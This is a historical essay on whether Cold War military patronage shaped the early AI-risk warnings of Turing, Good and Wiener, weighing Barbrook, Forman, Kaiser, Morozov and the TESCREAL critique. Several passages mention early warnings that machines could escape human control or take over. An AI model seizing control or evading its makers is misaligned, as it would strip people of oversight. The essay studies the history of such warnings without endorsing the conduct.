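# Did Military Funding Shape the First Warnings About Intelligent Machines? Turing, Good, Wiener and the Cold War

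## The argument that AI risk has military roots, and how to test it

Since the mid-twentieth century, scientists have warned that machines might one day escape human control, outdo the people who built them, or carry out a purpose nobody meant to give them. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory behind the modern computer, gave such warnings in 1951. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the science of control and communication in animals and machines), gave several, the best known in 1960. I. J. Good, a British statistician, added in the mid-1960s that machines able to design better machines might soon leave human intelligence far behind. This worry is now called AI risk, and a research field, AI safety, has grown up around it.

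Many critics trace the worry about AI to Silicon Valley and the beliefs of the people who made their money there. A common reply is that Turing, Good and Wiener voiced it decades earlier and thousands of miles away. Critics can answer that codebreaking and defence money paid for the places where these men worked, so perhaps the worry came from the ideology of the military instead of the technology companies. This is largely a historical question, and a good part of it can be tested against evidence.

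### The critique of Silicon Valley and the reply from history

The critique got its first well-known name in 1995, when Barbrook and Cameron's *The Californian Ideology* described a faith that combined the free spirit of the hippies with the business zeal of the yuppies. In their account, the mixture was held together by a belief that information technology would make everybody free and rich, with no need for politics. Their argument is an ideology critique, which claims that people hold a belief because it serves their group's interests or outlook rather than because of the evidence for it. The believers were skilled, well-paid technical workers, whom Barbrook and Cameron called the "virtual class".

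The essay criticizes optimists. It mentions artificial intelligence only briefly, as a dream of obtaining a strong and loyal slave, and does not discuss people who are afraid of machines. Schneider (2023) reports in *Polemic Becomes Canon* that Barbrook said the mixture could only have arisen in California in the 1990s, and would not have happened in Boston. Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), across the river from Boston, so his beliefs were not the Californian ideology in Barbrook's sense.

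A later critique by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres does deal with fear. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to humans remaking themselves through technology, spreading into space or meeting superhuman machines. Rationalism and Effective Altruism are communities devoted to better reasoning and to doing the most good, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that these movements together lie behind both the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, and the warnings that AGI could kill everyone. In Torres's account, both sides envision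 a technological paradise but disagree about how likely people are to reach it.

Gebru and Torres set out the full case in a 2024 paper. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces the AGI project to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and accuses the project's leaders of using the language of "safety" to escape accountability. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the critique to the AI safety movement as a whole, which it describes as having deep ties to eugenics. The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a milder, related argument in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025). He traces today's debates mainly to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge in the 1990s and the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky in the 2000s. Farrell grants that they built on older ideas and points to the science fiction of Isaac Asimov's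 generation, but his account does not include Turing, Good or Wiener.

The historical reply is based on their absence. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, gives the usual sequence of early warnings: Samuel Butler (1863) and Karel Čapek (1920) in fiction, then Turing, Wiener and Good. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* is a popular version that focuses on Wiener, who came decades before Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In their scholarly history, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) also begin the non-fictional story with Turing, though they call most writing on the subject before 2000 extremely speculative.

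Torres dates the TESCREAL bundle from the late 1980s, so it cannot have caused a 1951 broadcast. But the dates don't explain why the worry caught on in California when it did, or why companies that build AI now repeat it. A critic could accept every date and still hold that the bundle drives the present AI race. Gebru and Torres also trace the bundle's origins back beyond Silicon Valley, but through British and American eugenics rather than military budgets. Torres names the biologist Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

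### The relocation argument

The rejoinder about military budgets, which can be called the relocation argument, runs like this:

1. Turing, Good and Wiener, working in Britain and on the American East Coast, gave the first serious warnings about intelligent machines.
2. Military and intelligence agencies paid for the places where such work went on: Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre; MIT; and RAND, the research corporation that grew out of a US Air Force project.
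3. Patronage of this kind shapes what the people who receive it think and write.
4. A belief that a patron's interests have shaped deserves the same suspicion whether the patron is an air force or a technology company.

Conclusion: tracing AI risk thought back to these men replaces Silicon Valley's ideology with the military's, and so does not answer the critique.

Patronage means support for research by a body that pays, employs or equips the researcher and has purposes of its own. The argument combines claims from several sources. Premise 1 comes from the historical reply. Barbrook and Cameron state part of premise 2. They observe that computing relied on public money at key moments from Colossus, the electronic codebreaking machine at Bletchley Park, onwards, and that the American defence budget subsidised successive generations of computers. They say this to embarrass believers in the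 free market, and they count the money as a benefit. Something like premise 3 comes from historians of physics writing about lasers and particle accelerators. Premise 4 extends the ordinary logic of ideology critique. None of these writers draws the conclusion, though Barbrook came closer to it in a later book on AI and the Cold War, *Imaginary Futures* (2007).

The argument is most vulnerable at premise 3, because "shapes" can mean two things. In the weak version, military money made the work possible by paying for the computers that prompted it, the writers' salaries, or their time to speculate. In the strong version, the money affected what the warnings say, so Turing or Wiener would have described a different danger, or none, with a different funder. Only the strong version supports the conclusion, since a state scholarship can make a student's essay possible without making it praise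 the state. Barbrook and Cameron hold the weak version about Silicon Valley, where an anti-government ideology developed among people who depended on government contracts. The risk is using payrolls to prove the weak version and then drawing a conclusion that requires the strong one.

Dates also matter to premise 2. Between 1939 and 1945 Britain and the United States were in a total war and put large numbers of mathematicians to work on it. War service was therefore common both among those who later warned about machines and among the far larger number who never did, so it is a poor clue to why somebody warned. From about 1947 the Cold War brought peacetime contracts and grants, often running for years, to people who could in principle refuse them. A wartime job might have given a man an idea that he used twenty years later, but he could only have been anxious to please a sponsor in 1951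 or 1965 if he had one at the time.

### Five routes from a patron to a text

The claim that "the military influenced Turing" is nearly untestable because "influenced" is so vague. A more testable claim would specify how a patron could have affected a text, since each way would leave different evidence.

The plainest route is opportunity, in which the patron provides pay, machines, time or colleagues. Good worked alongside Turing at Bletchley Park, according to a Gizmodo account of Good's later life, and without the war the two might never have spent their evenings talking about thinking machines. Historians can establish this route from contracts, staff lists, acknowledgements and letters. It need not affect the wording of a text, and the weak version of the argument requires nothing more.

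Ideas developed for military problems can also be reused elsewhere. *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War* (Heyck and Kaiser, 2010) gives the example of game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose. Researchers developed it into a tool for the study of war, and it became vital to peace studies and even to evolutionary biology. Evidence of this kind of influence would be a term, equation or worked example that appears in both the military work and the later text, and that the later text's author had not used before. This would not show that the author also adopted military aims, since biologists used the mathematics of game theory without doing so.

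Selection affects who gets hired and heard, without anyone having to change an opinion. *Cold War Classroom*, a lecture by the MIT historian of physics David Kaiser (2020), includes a 1954 letter recommending a Harvard student for a post at Argonne, a laboratory of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The student had a Japanese surname, and the referee took care to mention the student's American citizenship, home in Honolulu and service in the Second World War. Showing selection requires comparing the people a patron supported with those it passed over. Hiring files, security clearances, guest lists and rejected manuscripts would allow that comparison, but a close reading of a single essay would not.

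Secrecy removes things from the public record. The British government kept the work at Bletchley Park secret until the 1970s, so Turing, who died in 1954, could never tell the public what he had seen machines do there. Evidence of secrecy's influence would be differences between a classified report and its public version, or passages that an author added once the rules relaxed. This explanation is easy to abuse, because we can't tell from an essay alone whether its author left out the war because the law forbade mentioning it or because it was irrelevant.

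Opposition is a form of influence in which the patron's conduct provokes the warning. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed a letter in which Wiener refused to send one of his wartime papers to a researcher working on guided missiles. The signs of opposition are refusals like this one, public quarrels and lost contracts, together with a text that names the patron's own purposes as the danger.

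If warnings that suit the generals and warnings that attack them both count as evidence of military influence, no text could count against the claim of influence. The relocation argument conflates two claims that should be kept separate, one about origins and one about ideology. A warning provoked by military work has military roots, in the sense that it would have read differently without that work. But it does not express the military's outlook, and premise 4 requires that it does. Evidence of opposition therefore supports the claim about origins but counts against the claim about ideology.

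### What historians found in physics

Historians have already spent decades on a similar question about American physics, and their debate shows what it takes to demonstrate an influence.

The argument began with Paul Forman's article "Behind Quantum Electronics" (1987), a study of national security as the basis of American physics between 1940 and 1960. According to figures that Kaiser takes from Forman, the military supplied 96 per cent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954. Forman argued that this money changed the character of physics as well as its size. Physicists drifted towards techniques and devices that their sponsors could use, including the forerunners of the laser, and told themselves that they were doing fundamental science. In Forman's words, the work had "merely instrumental significance to their military patrons".

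Daniel Kevles replied in "Cold War and Hot Physics" (1990) that to say money distorted physics, one must suppose a true course that physics would otherwise have followed, and that no such course exists. In his view, physics is what physicists do in the circumstances they find themselves in. Influence could still be shown, but anyone who claims it must say what they are comparing the work with. A warning about machines can be compared with what the same author wrote before doing military work, and with what others wrote who had never done any.

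Twenty years later, historians had moved some way from Forman. Heyck and Kaiser, in their introduction to a set of new studies, accepted that federal and often military money had enabled all kinds of research, but cautioned that its source and scale did not determine what the research found. Their best example is the Refugee Interview Project, a military-funded study of people who had left the Soviet Union. Its researchers concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wished to believe. In *Defending Cold War Science*, the historian Audra Wolfe agrees with Forman on one point, that the effects of military funding were pervasive and harmful, and that most of the money came with conditions even when patrons kept their distance. But she finds accounts that only follow the money increasingly claustrophobic. She also describes a conference at which colleagues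 heard the phrase "Cold War social science" as an accusation against their own teachers. Readers could easily hear the phrase "military roots" the same way.

Kaiser calls Forman's analysis "dollar determinism" and objects that it doesn't explain how patronage shapes ideas. His own research gives an example from the teaching of quantum mechanics. In the 1930s, American students had to write about what the theory meant, including the role of the observer and what uncertainty implies for explanation. By the 1950s, courses and exams had largely dropped these questions, and students learned to calculate. Military funding had grown enormously over the same years, so a reader of Forman might take it as the whole explanation.

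Kaiser considered several possible causes of the change and found that class size fit the evidence. Among graduate courses of the mid-1950s, those with a philosophical bent averaged about 13 students and gave nearly 13 per cent of their material to interpretation, while the pragmatic courses averaged about 39 students and gave it under 3 per cent. Kaiser sorted the courses by style, so the difference in interpretive material is expected, and the finding is the difference in enrolment. Foreign textbooks showed the same pattern. Canada and Britain had enrolment growth and textbooks similar to those in the United States, while textbooks in western Europe, where student numbers put little pressure on teachers after the war, kept their long philosophical sections. Kaiser rejected three other explanations. Physicists had not solved the puzzles, since research on them continued outside the United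 States. War work had not turned everyone who did it into a pragmatist, and he names exceptions. Employers' demands did not explain the change either, because a department's teaching style showed no correlation with where its students found jobs.

The military still played a part, because the crowded classrooms were partly a product of the Cold War. Officials spoke of physicists as a war asset to be stockpiled. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, physicists and officials repeated a claim that the Soviets were training two to three times as many engineers and applied scientists. The claim rested on a count that included graduates in agriculture and health. Congress voted about a billion dollars for education in defence-related fields. Defence policy therefore changed the content of physics teaching by filling lecture rooms, although the military had not asked for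 less philosophy. A historian who inferred the change in ideas directly from the budget would have been roughly right about the cause but wrong about how it worked.

Naomi Oreskes's *Science on a Mission* (2021) extends the debate to oceanography, where the US Navy was the main patron. The Navy wanted to find submarines and hide its own, so oceanographers learned a great deal about the water that ships and sound travel through and much less about ocean life. Secrecy also did damage by keeping measurements of the sea floor from geologists who needed them. The book revives part of Forman's case in a form that is harder to dismiss, because the influence shows up in the questions that nobody pursued. Testing for military influence on warnings about machines therefore means also looking at the dangers an author could have raised but did not.

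Kaiser could compare dozens of physics courses and 33 textbooks containing 6,261 problems. Turing, Good and Wiener left only a few relevant texts, and three cases are too few to establish a correlation, so the evidence for each man has to be examined separately. The physics figures also describe American universities, and don't show who paid a mathematician in Manchester in 1951.

### When an origin counts against a belief

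Even if the strong version were true, and some warning owed its content to military work, that would not be enough to show that the warning was false. Judging whether a belief is true or false by its origin alone is the genetic fallacy. A chemist may dream of a molecule's structure and be right about the molecule. Either side can commit the fallacy here, by treating the fact that Turing said so first as proof of danger or Air Force funding as disproof. But pointing to Turing is not a fallacy when it answers a claim about where the worry came from.

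Still, a warning's origin is sometimes evidence. If an author offers no argument and asks to be trusted, the reader has only the author's reliability to go on, and who paid the author bears on that. The reader can compare the probability that the author would give the warning if the danger were real with the probability that the author would give it if the danger were not. In an invented example, a cautious engineer would sound the alarm in 60 out of 100 cases where the danger was real and in 10 out of 100 where it was not, so hearing the alarm multiplies the odds of danger by six. A consultant whose sponsor rewards alarm would sound it 95 times out of 100 either way, so hearing it leaves the odds unchanged. The consultant's testimony is therefore not evidence of danger or of safety, but any argument the consultant gave can still be good.

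A warning's origin therefore matters more when the warning rests on its author's word than when it rests on argument. These early texts rely on both. Burden and his co-authors quote Turing's admission, in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. Readers can check his reasoning where he gave it, but where he was forecasting on instinct, it is fair to ask what had formed that instinct.

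Origins also matter when someone cites agreement as evidence. The historical reply is persuasive partly because three eminent men in two countries reached similar conclusions, so they seem to be three independent sources. If Good took the idea from Turing at Bletchley Park, there are only two. Shared employment could therefore weaken the reply even if no military purpose influenced what the men wrote.

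*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) distinguishes a concept, which is a general idea such as justice, from a conception, which is one detailed version of it. Applying this to AI safety, the paper argues that the beliefs critics label TESCREAL belong to one conception, with its own view of AGI's place in history, and that one can reject that conception and keep the concept. The distinction also limits what a discovery about military origins could overturn. If an early warning modeled its picture of machines on an enemy air force, that would count against the picture, but not against the general idea that a machine may do something other than what its makers wanted. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of such ideas, begins in 1863, long before the Cold War.

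The critics also make an argument that doesn't depend on ancestry. In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system as ill-defined as AGI for safety. That objection would hold whatever AGI's builders believed about eugenics. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a hostile reply, Brennan contends that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, since whether someone worries more about AI or the climate depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years. This does not fully answer Gebru and Torres, who also object to who holds power and who gets harmed. But Brennan is right that tracing where these ideas came from cannot settle how dangerous AI is.

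### The questions for each case

The argument raises four questions about each author. The first is who funded the author in the year of the warning and the years just before it. A wartime post counts separately, as a possible source of ideas and friendships.

The next step is to establish from the text which machines each man warned about, what he thought could go wrong, who would suffer, and what he wanted done. Short quotations have made the three sound more alike than they were, and a claim that military work shaped a warning has to be about something the warning contains.

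The next question is what in it traces to military work, and by which of the five routes. The strong version requires a concept, an example or a conspicuous gap that the military work explains and that is not found in earlier or unfunded writing. A shared employer is not enough.

The last question is whether something other than military work would explain the same passage. For Turing, a rival explanation already exists. The physicist Douglas Hartree had assured the public that computers would take over labour but not thought, and *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) reports Turing's answer that the masters were as liable to be replaced as the servants. The same paper finds that Turing was suspicious of machines controlled by a few people. If his warning came from these concerns, it owed more to an argument about class and expertise than to his work in codebreaking.

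## Richard Barbrook's case that AI was a Cold War ideology

Twelve years after he and Andy Cameron named the Californian ideology, Barbrook (2007) argued in *Imaginary Futures* that the dream of thinking machines caught on in Cold War America because it suited the armed forces and their suppliers. Anyone who makes the relocation argument could fairly cite the book. But Barbrook ties military interests to the belief that machines will soon think and will serve us. He places the fear of such machines among the military's critics.

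### The IBM pavilion

Barbrook calls the promised version of a technology its "imaginary future" and is interested in how the promise changes people's view of the machine they already have. Somebody who believes today's computer is an early model of an electronic brain will care less about what today's computer is for.

Not every such promise misleads. At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors showed a model of a country of suburbs and motorways. The model exaggerated the use of the car, which nearly every visitor had already ridden in, and 25 years later much of it had come true. The main attractions at the 1964 fair, on the same site, were space rockets, nuclear reactors and large computers, all of which, Barbrook argues, came out of preparations for war. Exhibitors presented the rockets as forerunners of holiday trips to the moon, the reactors as a step towards electricity too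 cheap to meter, and the computers as early versions of thinking machines. In his view, these promises had to both exaggerate and keep visitors from thinking about nuclear war.

IBM put on one of the most popular shows. A bank of 500 seats lifted visitors into a white, egg-shaped theatre, where a twelve-minute film and slide show by the designers Charles and Ray Eames explained that computers solve problems the same way people do. On the ground floor, machines read handwriting and translated Russian into English. Barbrook compares the pavilion, where the Russian translator was the only hint of IBM's military business, with the company's orders. IBM had named its 701 computer of 1952 the Defense Calculator, and only the military and arms makers bought it. In 1953 the company won the contract for the computers of SAGE, the network that watched for Soviet bombers. It also sold the Air Force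 a machine for guiding nuclear missiles, and the first order for the System/360, the range it launched just before the fair, came from a builder of fighter planes.

Barbrook overstates parts of his case. He writes that SAGE could order American bombers to destroy Soviet cities, but SAGE was an air-defence system that directed fighters and missiles against incoming aircraft. IBM undoubtedly benefited from military money, but there is much less evidence that it talked about thinking machines to hide this. Barbrook infers the motive from what the pavilion left out. The boldest prediction in his description, that machines would probably duplicate the powers of the brain within a decade, was made by the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon in 1960, but IBM said only, in its advertisement, that computers used the visitor's "own everyday way of reasoning".

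IBM had once been open enough about its military customers to call a product the Defense Calculator. Barbrook argues that the threat of mutual annihilation had since made the weapons embarrassing. In an earlier version of the argument, *New York Prophecies* (2004), he points to the Cuban missile crisis, two years before the fair. That is plausible, but a company entertaining families would probably have left out the missiles anyway. Barbrook went to the fair himself when he was seven, and the rockets are the only thing he clearly remembers from it. His father was on the way to a year's post at MIT, under an exchange scheme that American intelligence paid for.

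The promise of intelligent machines also had a commercial use that did not depend on the Cold War. Barbrook writes at length about offices, where firms bought computers to replace clerks. Talk of thinking machines let IBM promise workers a life of leisure with robot servants, while its salesmen told managers they would need fewer staff. Barbrook grants that IBM would have had to go into computing even without military contracts, because computers were about to make its older office machines obsolete.

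The promise also predates the Cold War. Barbrook traces the friendly robot to 1939, when Westinghouse exhibited a talking metal man called Electro, and to the stories Isaac Asimov began writing soon afterwards. Before that, he says, nearly every tale of an artificial being followed *Frankenstein*, in which the creature turns on its maker. By his dates, the fear is older than the reassurance, and both are older than the electronic computer. The Cold War could have spread the reassuring version by giving rich institutions a reason to repeat it.

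### Von Neumann's cybernetics and Wiener's

Barbrook explains the split between promise and warning through two mathematicians, Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann. They were friends, and both attended the Macy conferences, which began in 1946 and brought together natural and social scientists in search of a common theory. Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the war but refused to do military research afterwards. Von Neumann helped develop the atomic bomb, built a computer with military money and, early in the Cold War, wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it acquired nuclear weapons.

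In Barbrook's telling, Wiener and von Neumann developed left-wing and right-wing versions of cybernetics from the same science. Wiener's version was about keeping people in charge of their machines. He warned that workers would have to compete with automatic machines as if they were competing with slave labor, and that people might lose control of what they had built, like characters in the *Thousand and One Nights* who let out a genie. Von Neumann started from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's theory, which described nerve cells as switches. If a brain consists of switches, a machine with enough of them ought to think, and Barbrook says that von Neumann made building such a machine the mission of the new university computer science departments.

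This served the sponsors in two ways. A researcher who programmed war games for the military could see the work as a step towards artificial intelligence. And if cybernetics was about thinking machines, then von Neumann could count as its founder, with Turing as his forerunner, and the awkward Wiener could be left out of its history.

Barbrook divides Wiener and von Neumann too neatly into hero and villain. To illustrate the military use of von Neumann's ideas, he quotes a discussion of machines that could replace parts damaged in air raids. But McCulloch brought up the air raids, and von Neumann replied only that these were questions of quantity. In the review *Up for Grabs*, Barker (2008) accepts Wiener as the book's hero and von Neumann as its first villain, but complains that Barbrook overplays the influence of intellectuals. Writing about the social scientists of the 1960s, Barker suggests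 that the powerful may simply use such people while they are convenient and then drop them. The point fits von Neumann too. Barker also recalls that Wiener inspired Soviet reformers who hoped to run a planned economy through an interactive computer network, until Brezhnev restored central control. Wiener's science attracted both sides in the Cold War, so it had no fixed politics.

Barbrook's account of the funding supports the same conclusion. Citing the historian Steve Heims, he says that the foundation behind the Macy conferences also passed on secret funds from American intelligence. If so, Wiener and von Neumann attended meetings backed by the same patron and came away with opposite politics. Von Neumann's politics also predated his military contracts. Barbrook dates his hatred of socialism to 1919, when a revolutionary government in Hungary nationalised his family's bank. The military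 therefore exerted influence by selection, funding von Neumann generously and doing without Wiener, and had no need to change von Neumann's mind.

Of the founders of computing discussed here, von Neumann best fits the relocation argument's picture of a scientist aligned with his patron, because he took military funding and shared the military's aims. But he is not one of the three whose warnings the argument is about. If military patronage tended to produce warnings about machines, we would expect a prominent one from him. In his essay "Can We Survive Technology?" (1955), he worries mostly about nuclear weapons and deliberate control of the climate, not about machines that escape human control.

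The book supports only part of the relocation argument. Barbrook gives good evidence that military money paid for much of early computing, but a weaker case that it shaped what people said about thinking machines. On his account, the money shaped what people promised about the machines, while the warnings embarrassed the sponsors. He describes IBM as determined to counter the idea, raised by its own publicity, that machines might replace people altogether. If he is right, the link between the sponsors and the warnings was opposition.

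If military publicity made thinking machines seem close, it also made warnings about them more believable. A defender of the relocation argument could add that the promise and the warnings both assume machines can be intelligent. But this explains why people listened to the warnings, not why anyone gave them. People can also share a factual belief without sharing an outlook, just as disarmament campaigners and weapons designers agree that nuclear weapons work but disagree about building them.

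### Turing, Good and a misquoted subtitle

Barbrook can put promise and warning on opposite sides partly because he omits that some people offered both. He calls Turing the first prophet of artificial intelligence and describes the imitation game, Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. He also describes Turing's belief that computers would take over routine mental work, citing the closing pages of a talk from about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". Turing ends that talk by saying that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, but Barbrook does not mention this in his chapters on Turing and cybernetics. In the same chapters, he cites the 1951 broadcast "Can Digital Computers Think?" for Turing's ideas about free will but omits the warning that follows them.

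I. J. Good is not in the book's index. The book describes Vernor Vinge as one of two Californians waiting patiently for a robot redeemer, but in his 1993 essay on the "singularity", the moment when machines overtake people, Vinge named human extinction as a possible result.

The omission matters most for Turing, who in a single talk both looked forward to thinking machines and expected them to take over. Unlike Wiener, he did not publicly oppose the arms race, so Barbrook's explanation of the warnings does not cover him. Military work may have shaped both Turing's hope and his warning, only the hope, or neither. *Imaginary Futures* cannot settle this, because its argument about Turing concerns only the hope.

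Barbrook also misquotes the subtitle of Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* as "command and control in the animal and the machine". Wiener wrote "control and communication". The error is small, but a reader could mistake it for evidence because it makes the founding text of cybernetics sound military. Barbrook uses "command and control" in its military sense a few pages earlier, when he describes how radio let commanders direct forces over huge distances. The misquotation even hurts his own argument, because it drops the word "communication" and he admires Wiener for insisting that information must flow in both directions.

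### Edwards, Jansen and Morozov

Paul Edwards had covered some of the same material in *The Closed World* (1996), a history of computers and Cold War thought that Barbrook cites in a single footnote. Edwards argued that computers, with SAGE as a leading example, let American strategists imagine the world as one closed system that they could watch and control from the centre. In his account, psychologists and AI researchers whose work grew out of military problems came to describe the mind as a processor of information. He writes mainly about AI research and the language around it, though he also discusses films in which military computers seize power, such as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, and reads them as products of the same culture. But that film came out in 1970, after Turing, Wiener and Good had all given their warnings.

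The media scholar Sue Curry Jansen comes nearer to the relocation argument. In *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), which reprints a 2002 essay with a new introduction, she calls the early AI programme "a Cold War ideological formation" and, in part, a cover story. The cover story was the scientists' claim that their research was "pure". They were taking Pentagon money while some of their colleagues feared for the independence of the universities and congressional committees were hunting for communists. Calling the work pure helped with both problems, since a chess program did not look like weapons research or politics. Jansen's claim is about AI research, and the cover story protected the researchers. The American programme she describes also took shape after a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, five years after Turing's broadcast.

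Jansen argues that warnings of doom can distract people, just as promises of salvation can. Science fiction spread both kinds of story, and both made AI seem like a power with a mind and destiny of its own. People then paid less attention to the military, political and economic interests promoting it. This could be true no matter who paid the storytellers, because the argument concerns the stories' effect. But it fits some warnings badly, since Wiener, as Barbrook describes him, drew attention to the generals and employers who would own the machines.

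Jansen adds that when the Cold War ended, computer scientists transferred its doomsday scenarios to computer programs. Her examples include intelligent robots exterminating humanity. This would be a case of ideas carrying over from a military setting, but while the timing may fit warnings from the 1990s, it does not fit those from 1951. Karel Čapek's robots had already wiped out humanity on stage a quarter of a century before the first atomic bomb.

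She also doesn't dismiss every prophecy of doom. Some of the scientists she quotes predict the end of humanity cheerfully, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to squeeze biological humans out of existence. She sides instead with Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who warned in 2000 that robotics, genetics and nanotechnology could be more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction. She values his essay's call for public debate about technologies that strategists, contractors and entrepreneurs had been shaping among themselves. She objects to treating the outcome as fate, an objection that applies much more to Moravec than to Joy.

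*The AI We Deserve* (Morozov, Eno and colleagues, 2024), a forum in the magazine Boston Review, returned to the military origins of AI. In the lead essay, Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, asks what computer science might have become without the Cold War. He complains that the early researchers equated intelligence with reaching a fixed goal, because the armies, ministries and corporations behind the research wanted that from their own staff. In his view, this idea of intelligence left no room for curiosity or play. One of his examples is the General Problem Solver of 1957, a program that Simon and two colleagues wrote with support from RAND. It worked best on problems with clear goals and unchanging rules. Another is the Perceptron, an early neural network whose proposed uses included finding enemy targets in satellite pictures.

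Morozov's best evidence concerns which research got funded. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said later that American AI would have developed much more slowly if researchers had had to persuade advisory committees of physicists, biologists and psychologists to pay for it. Instead, the Defense Department's research agency paid for it and hardly consulted the scientific establishment. But Morozov also quotes an AI researcher's 1997 remark that if the field was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master".

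One of Morozov's cases is also evidence against a purely military explanation. In the early 1970s, Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile began Project Cybersyn, a computer system to help workers manage key industries. The project combined open debate about national alternatives with ordinary administrative efficiency. Evidently, a government that Washington regarded as an enemy also saw appeal in using computers to pursue set goals.

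Morozov does not think that AI's origins condemn it. Schneier and Sanders (2024) agree in *Trust Issues*, one of the eight replies. They accept that the Defense Department often provided the seed money, but deny that this leaves AI "irreparably tainted", since earlier generations of inventors hardly intended today's tools. Their argument, too, is about the technology rather than the warnings.

The forum also undermines Barbrook's 2007 claim that everyday experience of computers had exposed artificial intelligence as a contradiction in terms. He relied on that claim when he argued that the dream survived because it was useful to the powerful. Morozov, who cannot program, had ChatGPT write him a language-learning app in less than an afternoon, and he observes that the people who said AI would never succeed are now in difficulty. If AI was achievable after all, scientists in the 1950s may have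 promised it because they believed it was possible.

Morozov's essay is about research, and he mentions killer robots only in passing, but he provides material for a better version of the relocation argument than Barbrook's. Some warnings describe a machine that pursues its goal with no sense of what people really wanted. If Cold War institutions taught researchers to think of intelligence as the pursuit of fixed goals, they also helped shape how those warnings depict the machine. The military would then have influenced the content of the warnings through ideas. But if the military's preferences had led engineers to build single-minded machines, people would have more reason to worry about them.

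## Alan Turing: who paid, and what he said about machines taking control

Turing thought that getting a machine to think would be much like teaching a child, which does not fit Morozov's picture of intelligence as the pursuit of a fixed goal. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes a 1948 report in which Turing mocked a mind that only follows orders. A person with such a mind would carry out the most ridiculous commands, then sink into a coma when there were none left to obey. The machines that Turing expected to trouble people were ones that had learned to outthink them. If military work shaped his warnings, it did so in some other way, which the dates of his jobs help to narrow down.

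### Turing's employers up to 1948

Turing wrote the paper that made his name, "On Computable Numbers" (1936), as a fellow of King's College, Cambridge. It answered a question he had met in lectures by the mathematician Max Newman, which was whether there is a definite method for deciding if any given mathematical statement can be proved. To define "method" precisely, Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. He then showed that one "universal" machine could do the work of any other if given that machine's table, which is the principle of the modern computer. The military had no part in this work. Anderson (2007), in *Was the Manchester Baby conceived at Bletchley Park?*, quotes a letter in which Newman says that Turing had worked without supervision or criticism from anyone.

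Military work came soon afterwards. According to Hodges's *Alan Turing*, Turing spent 1936 to 1938 at Princeton, where the prospect of war with Germany led him to study ciphers and start building a cipher machine. Back in Cambridge, he lived on his fellowship and worked part-time for the Government Code and Cypher School, the British codebreaking agency. When Britain declared war in September 1939, he joined its staff at Bletchley Park full-time. He designed the British Bombe, a machine for finding the settings of the German Enigma cipher, and headed Hut 8, the section that read German naval messages. Later he became a general consultant to Bletchley Park and worked with one assistant, Donald Bayley, to build a system for scrambling speech. In 1944 he was already talking to Bayley about "building a brain".

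In October 1945 Turing moved to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a civilian government laboratory, to design a computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). The armed services had some interest in such work. The Admiralty, the Ministry of Supply and the War Office had members on a 1944 committee that called for a central mathematical station. Turing's list of problems for the ACE, which Anderson reprints, begins with range tables, used for aiming guns. It also includes a jigsaw puzzle, chess positions and the number of butchers due to leave the army. But in 1946 Turing wrote to Ross Ashby, another early student of brain-like machines, that he was more interested in modelling the brain than in practical computing.

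The NPL was slow to build the ACE. Turing spent the 1947–48 academic year on leave in Cambridge, studying neurology and physiology. He resigned from the NPL in May 1948 to take a post under Newman at Manchester.

### Who paid at Manchester

Newman had run the section at Bletchley Park that used Colossus. He became professor of pure mathematics at Manchester in 1945 and set about getting a computer. In 1946 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, gave him a grant of £35,000, made up of £20,000 for construction and £3,000 a year for five years for salaries. The money came from the Treasury. According to the University of Manchester's *The Mathematics Department and the Mark 1*, Newman stressed pure mathematics partly to overcome resistance to paying for a second computer, since the ACE was going to serve mainly applied mathematics. He also seems to have meant it, as he hoped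 to try the machine on problems in algebra and topology.

Wartime organisations helped the Manchester computer project. In December 1945 a lorry and trailer took between seven and nine tons of parts from Bletchley Park to Manchester under escort, including material from two dismantled Colossus machines. The Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), which had developed radar, paid the engineer Tom Kilburn and supplied components for the "Baby", the prototype that ran its first program in June 1948. Historians disagree about how much TRE's help mattered. According to the University of Manchester account, TRE in effect funded the Baby. Anderson replies that this ignores the mathematicians' side of the project, and estimates that first-year spending was about £850 from the grant and £600 from TRE. Turing arrived in Manchester after the Baby was working.

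The grant paid Turing's salary from the autumn of 1948. The official reasons for appointing him, dated 15 October, were his 1936 paper and his two years of work on the ACE. In 1950 the construction money and the unspent half of the salary money went on a building for the next computer, so by the time of the 1951 talks the university was probably paying Turing from other funds.

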